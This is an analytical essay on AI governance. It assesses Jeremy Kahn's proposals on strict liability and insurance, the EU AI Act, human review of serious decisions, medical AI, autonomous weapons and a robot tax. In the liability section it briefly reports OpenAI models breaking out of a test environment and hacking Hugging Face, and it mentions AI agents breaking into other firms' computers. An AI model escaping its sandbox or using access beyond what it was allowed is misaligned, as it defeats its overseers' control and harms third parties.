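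Supporters mainly argue that a company that expects to pay for damage has a financial reason to look for dangers and build protections before release, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains. Negligence law also encourages precautions, but only those a court would think to demand. Keith Porcaro, in Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, compares AI to blasting with dynamite, where debris can land in the wrong place even when everyone has been careful. Courts hold the blaster strictly liable for the resulting harm. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, thinks courts should apply the same rule to the creation of powerful systems that nobody understands.

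Axios reported that courts are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, victims would have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, for example, a negligence claim would have depended on how well OpenAI had secured the test. Under strict liability, showing that the models did the damage would have been enough.

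### Kahn's three downsides

The summary of Kahn's October newsletter lists three problems with strict liability: it might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

Strict liability would make Kahn's 2024 worry about open-source AI more serious. Under SB 1047, an open-source developer could have argued that it had been careful, but strict liability removes that defence. A developer that cannot control or even see how people use its model may therefore decide not to publish it. The law would also be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer, so Americans might stop releasing open models while hackers kept downloading foreign ones.

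Kahn's warning that liability could push developers into their customers' businesses is new. If a developer must pay for whatever goes wrong when a law firm uses its model, it may prefer to sell legal services itself, where it controls how the model is used and keeps the revenue. That would hurt the specialist companies that Kahn hoped would build copilots for accountants, doctors and lawyers. It also complicates his 2024 view that it is unfair to charge a firm that fine-tunes a model for a fault in the original training, because the more of the damages the developer pays, the more reason it has to take over its customer's work. Dividing liability according to fault would reduce that pressure. Satyen Sangani asked him in 2024 how anyone would know whether fine-tuning had caused a failure. Kahn replied that an agency could adjust the rules over time, but that would not help a judge who has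 to decide a case now.

European law offers a compromise. In *The EU is crafting liability laws for A.I. products that cause injuries*, Kahn (2022) wrote that the whole world should pay attention to the changes. The EU's justice commissioner said opaque AI software had made them necessary. The Commission dropped one proposal, but the EU adopted a revised product liability directive in 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It makes manufacturers of software, including AI, liable for defective products even if they were careful. The victim must still show a defect, although a court may presume one when the technology makes proof too difficult. The directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, which protects volunteers but not companies that release models as part of their business.

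Legal scholars have expanded on the doubt about whether strict liability would work. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) rejects it as a rule for all AI, but acknowledges its appeal, since a victim may struggle to prove a defect in a neural network with billions of inscrutable numbers. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) would decide case by case whether to impose it, based on what risk remains after reasonable precautions, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Under his test, strict liability doesn't suit an AI financial adviser, because a market crash hurts all its clients at once and the adviser can't prevent it. Strict liability makes more sense when AI agents break into other companies' computers, because their developer can do a good deal to prevent that.

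Ramakrishnan (2026) raises a deeper objection in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Society relies on frontier developers to discover the dangers in their own models, and liability after the event is, on its own, inadequate and "in certain respects perverse". A company expecting lawsuits may avoid looking for problems or writing them down. Strict liability eases this somewhat, because the company would pay whether or not it had known. Ramakrishnan proposes regulating in advance, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate the risks properly, which is close to what Kahn proposed in 2024. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, likewise supports liability but objects to people on the libertarian right who use it as an argument against regulation.

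### Could anyone afford the damages?

Strict liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Weil concedes that some AI harms would be too large for any court to enforce a judgment. He proposes awarding punitive damages in smaller cases, when an accident that did limited harm could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk it took while it was still solvent and courts still functioned. The main difficulty would be estimating the damage from a catastrophe that did not happen.

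Insurance could provide more money, and an insurer could refuse to cover a company that cut corners. But Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported that Anthropic warned in the filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Anthropic's insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and a major cyberattack could cost far more. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, warns that insurers are already pulling back from AI.

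Anat Lior, who studies insurance and AI, doubts the retreat will last. In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, she argues that insurers can extend their existing technology and cyber policies to AI, and compares it to cars and aircraft, whose risks society came to accept. But car crashes happen often and mostly one at a time, so insurers can estimate their cost and spread it across millions of drivers. A flaw in one widely used AI model could produce thousands of claims on the same day, and insurers would have no past losses to help them set premiums.

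*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier companies insure one another through a jointly owned insurer, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Members would have a reason to watch one another because they would help pay for each other's accidents, and they would understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer does. American nuclear operators already share costs in a similar way under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each carries private insurance and contributes to a common fund if an accident's damages exceed that coverage, and the law caps their total liability. An AI pool would have only a handful of members, all rivals, and the public would still have to pay the remaining costs of a large enough disaster.

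## What rules should govern how AI is used?

Kahn wants most AI rules to depend on what people use a system for, with the strictest rules for uses that can ruin or end a life. In 2024 he praised the European Union's AI Act for taking this approach. He also proposed rules for high-consequence decisions, medicine, weapons and layoffs.

### The EU AI Act

In autumn 2024, Kahn told Alation that the AI Act's main principles were "very sensible". He liked its focus on the deployer and its risk-based approach, in which a company's duties grow with the danger of the use. He also agreed with its exception for models so general that the law has to regulate the model itself. But he thought critics who called the Act too onerous for small businesses might have a point.

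The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. It also lists high-risk uses, including hiring, education, credit, welfare benefits and border control. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the training data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Most other uses carry few duties, though a chatbot's developer must make sure users know they are talking to a machine.

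Kahn overstated the Act's focus on deployers. Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on developers. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell people when it has played a part in a decision about them. Public bodies, lenders and some insurers must also assess the effect on people's rights before they first use such a system. A bank that buys credit-scoring software therefore has duties, but the company that sold the software has more. There is a case for the focus Kahn described, since the bank knows its customers and the seller may never meet them, but only the seller can correct the training data.

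The European Commission drafted the Act in 2021, and legislators added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training material. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. Its developer must then test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

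By 2026 the EU had accepted part of the complaint about burdens. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the Act, acknowledges that compliance was proving harder than expected, but attributes this more to late technical standards and slow national authorities than to the rules themselves. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys. Lawmakers also simplified the paperwork for small and mid-sized companies and relaxed a duty to train staff in AI, which had burdened smaller firms. Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

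The timetable for the rules on general-purpose models did not change. ComplexDiscovery reported that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises those models, would still get its full enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. So the EU can already enforce the part of the Act that Kahn regarded as an exception, while companies have another year or more to prepare for most of the rules on use.

### A global standard, or products withheld from Europe?

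Kahn told Alation that companies might follow the Act everywhere, as many did with Europe's privacy law, the GDPR. He said some might instead decide they could do without Europe, which would split the market. He did not say which he thought more likely.

No company has to obey the high-risk rules yet, so they cannot have become a global standard. Kaminski and Selbst doubt that other countries will copy the Act, because it relies on European product-safety law and standards bodies, and pressure to deregulate is growing on both sides of the Atlantic. A few governments have borrowed the general idea. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

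Kahn's first forecast has been more accurate for general-purpose models. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act, although Meta refused. Companies usually sell the same model in America that they test for European regulators.

Companies did withhold products from Europe, but the delay often lasted only months, and the AI Act was seldom the main reason. Apple held back its AI features from the EU in 2024, citing the bloc's competition rules for large platforms, and released them there the following spring. Meta kept its image-processing Llama models out of the EU after a dispute over whether privacy law let it train on users' posts. Kahn had attributed such decisions to worries about the AI Act, but changing the Act alone would not have brought all these products to Europe sooner.

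### Keeping people in charge of serious decisions

Kahn said his most important recommendation was to keep human judgement and empathy central. In July 2024, he applied it to law enforcement, military affairs, lending and social welfare.

The simplest way to put this into law is to require a person to approve each decision, but that may not be enough. At the Fortune talk in mid-2024, Kahn himself predicted that people would tend to defer to AI's judgement and think less critically as a result.

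A 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* supports Kahn. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had made wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. This also weakens Kahn's case for copilots, because the novices he hopes they will help were the worst at noticing the software's mistakes.

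The AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. But the developer decides how much oversight the system needs, and Kaminski and Selbst point out an exemption that could encourage token reviewers. A developer can declare that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk if it plays only a minor part in a human decision. A company might therefore be able to avoid most of the duties by adding a person to the process, even if that person doesn't really decide anything. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, so it probably doesn't apply to most credit scoring.

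Europe's top court has been stricter about token human review. EU privacy law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A bank therefore cannot avoid the law just by having an employee formally approve the result.

To make Kahn's rule work, regulators would probably have to test the reviewers as well as the software. They could slip known errors into a reviewer's caseload and count how many the reviewer catches, or require reviewers to record their own view before they see the software's output. Both would take time, which a welfare office that bought the software to clear a backlog may not have.

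Kahn wants empathy as well as accuracy. Empathy requires someone who can listen, for example to a borrower who missed payments while in hospital. One compromise would let software approve loans and benefits but leave every refusal to a person, so that human attention went to the people with most to lose. This would not work for policing, where the harmful decision is usually to approve a stop or an arrest.

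### Medicine and professional standards

Kahn told Alation that the US Food and Drug Administration should judge medical AI by whether it improves patients' health. This is his most specific proposal for governing how AI is used. Most medical AI devices reach the US market through a route that requires the maker to show only that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

A Swedish trial of breast screening shows that the higher standard is achievable. Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists working with the software found 29% more cancers, and no more cancers than usual appeared between screenings. The trial also shows that Kahn's rule could cause long delays. It began in 2021 and reported its main result in 2026, by which time a developer might have replaced the software several times. The FDA could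 instead approve a system provisionally and withdraw it if patients did no better, though some patients would bear the risk while the evidence came in.

Sangani asked Kahn who would decide what counts as a good outcome, and feared it would be whoever had the money and power. An insurer may want a cheap visit, while a patient wants to stay healthy. Sangani complained that his own doctors, hurrying to the next appointment, recorded advice they had never given him.

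Kahn replied that government should police business models that reward bad care, but that professional bodies could set many of the standards. He argued that no profession wants its standards to fall, and that a medical body would condemn the false notes Sangani described even if individual doctors profited from them.

Professional bodies know what good work looks like, but they also protect their members from competition. An accountants' association would have a reason to set too high a standard for a copilot that let bookkeepers do accountants' work. A medical association might set too low a standard for software that saved its members time without helping patients. Kahn's test of outcomes would guard against both problems, as long as someone outside the profession ran it.

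### Autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so Kahn's principle has the least legal support in warfare, where mistakes can kill people. In Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (September 2024), he called for governments to regulate the spread of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. He described AI in warfare as "truly terrifying" and said the technology used in Ukraine, and some of what had happened in Gaza, had brought the world close to scenarios that human rights campaigners had feared for decades.

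The war in Gaza may be another case in which human review added little. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers had sometimes spent about twenty seconds approving a target marked by a system called Lavender. The Israeli military replied that its analysts examined targets independently. If the report is right, a person was formally in charge of each strike but sometimes had little time to judge the target.

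In the book's chapter on war, Kahn argues that autonomous weapons push conflicts towards total war, in which a whole society becomes a target. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI, told 80,000 Hours that, politically, people will probably "have to suffer and die for wars to end". If he is right, a government whose machines do most of the fighting could lose thousands of them without much pressure to surrender, and its enemy may attack its people instead. Scharre also warned of a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate faster than anyone can intervene, much as trading software has caused sudden crashes in financial markets.

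The argument has limits, because a government that wanted to avoid a wider war would still have reasons to hold back, and more accurate weapons could spare civilians. But accuracy protects civilians only if the attacker wants to spare them, and cheap autonomous weapons also make it easier to attack many people at once.

Governments have not waited for rules before using AI in war. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discussed fully autonomous weapons already being tested while the United States fought what the programme called America's first full-scale AI war, in Iran. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that existing rules suit older autonomous weapons, which follow fixed instructions, better than AI systems whose decisions are hard to interpret.

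International talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. The Nation (2023) reported that Austria and several Latin American countries had for years sought a ban under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty. Its members decide by consensus, so any military power can block a ban. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further consultations, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The UN secretary-general had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, and the convention's expert group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. No treaty specifically limiting these weapons is in force.

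The regulation Kahn calls for would be easier to achieve than a ban. Governments could agree, for instance, to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons or to limit autonomous weapons to areas without civilians. They would still struggle to check compliance, because a software update can let a drone that used to wait for approval act without it.

### The robot tax

Kahn wants a robot tax to steer companies towards AI that complements workers, and he also regards it as a safety measure. He told Alation that many of the things that could go wrong with AI depend on no person being left in the process. The tax is not a response to mass unemployment, which he called "a complete red herring" at the Fortune talk. He expected plenty of jobs, although they would change repeatedly over a career.

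The tax would apply to a company that deploys AI and makes mass layoffs while its profits grow. Kahn kept these conditions crude on purpose. Some economists had suggested to him that the tax should depend on how much better the automated system was than the workers it replaced, but he thought a tax agency would struggle to work that out.

Kahn did not tell Alation what the tax rate would be or how many layoffs would trigger it. This example assumes that "mass layoffs" means dismissing at least 10% of staff in a year and the tax is $20,000 for each dismissed worker. Four hypothetical firms each start with 1,000 workers and introduce AI during the year.

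| Firm | Annual profit | What happens to 200 jobs | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Rises from $50 million to $60 million | Dismisses claims staff and gives their work to AI | $4 million |
| Retailer | Falls from $5 million to a $10 million loss | Dismisses shop staff to survive | None |
| Bank | Rises from $50 million to $60 million | Does not replace staff who leave | None |
| Manufacturer | Rises from $50 million to $60 million | Closes a factory whose product no longer sells, and uses AI only in marketing | $4 million |

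The rule works as Kahn intends for the insurer and the retailer. The bank removes as many jobs as the insurer but pays nothing. It fired nobody, which may be a good reason to treat it more gently, but the people it would have hired lose their chance of a job. They might include the workers Kahn hopes will rejoin the middle class. The manufacturer pays for layoffs that had nothing to do with AI.

Even the insurer may not change its plans. If each job cost $60,000 a year, the insurer would save $12 million a year and recover the tax in four months. A higher tax rate would deter it more, but would also give it a stronger reason to copy the bank.

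Sangani objected that it is hard to attribute layoffs to AI. Kahn replied that the tax office would not have to. If a company was making a big effort to automate, growing its profits and shedding many workers, the law would assume that automation had caused the layoffs. This makes the tax workable but puts the company at a disadvantage. The law could let the company rebut the assumption, which would bring back the question of causation but put the burden of proof on the company.

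Sangani also warned of perverse effects. When Congress required food labels to list sesame, some manufacturers added sesame to their products to avoid having to keep it out of their production lines. A robot tax could likewise lead companies to spread their layoffs over several years or use contractors, whom they can drop without laying off any employees.

Kahn's definition of a thriving company also varies. He told Alation that rising profits would be enough, but in the Washington AI Network interview he required both revenue and profits to be growing. If the insurer's sales were flat and its profits rose only because it had stopped paying 200 salaries, it would owe the tax under the first definition but not the second. The second definition would miss some of the clearest cases of workers being replaced.

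Economists who have modelled taxes on robots tend to favour small or temporary ones. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated that the best rate for reducing inequality was between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that a tax makes sense while the workforce includes people too far into their careers to change occupation, and that governments should drop it once those people have left. Both studies modelled taxes on machines rather than on layoffs, so they support Kahn's aim more than his design.

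Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimate that, after its 2017 tax cuts, the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at only about 5%. This gap encourages companies to automate even when a machine is barely better than the worker it replaces. Lower taxes on wages would give companies a reason to keep hiring without penalizing a manufacturer that closes a factory. But they would reduce government revenue, whereas Kahn's proposed tax would increase it.
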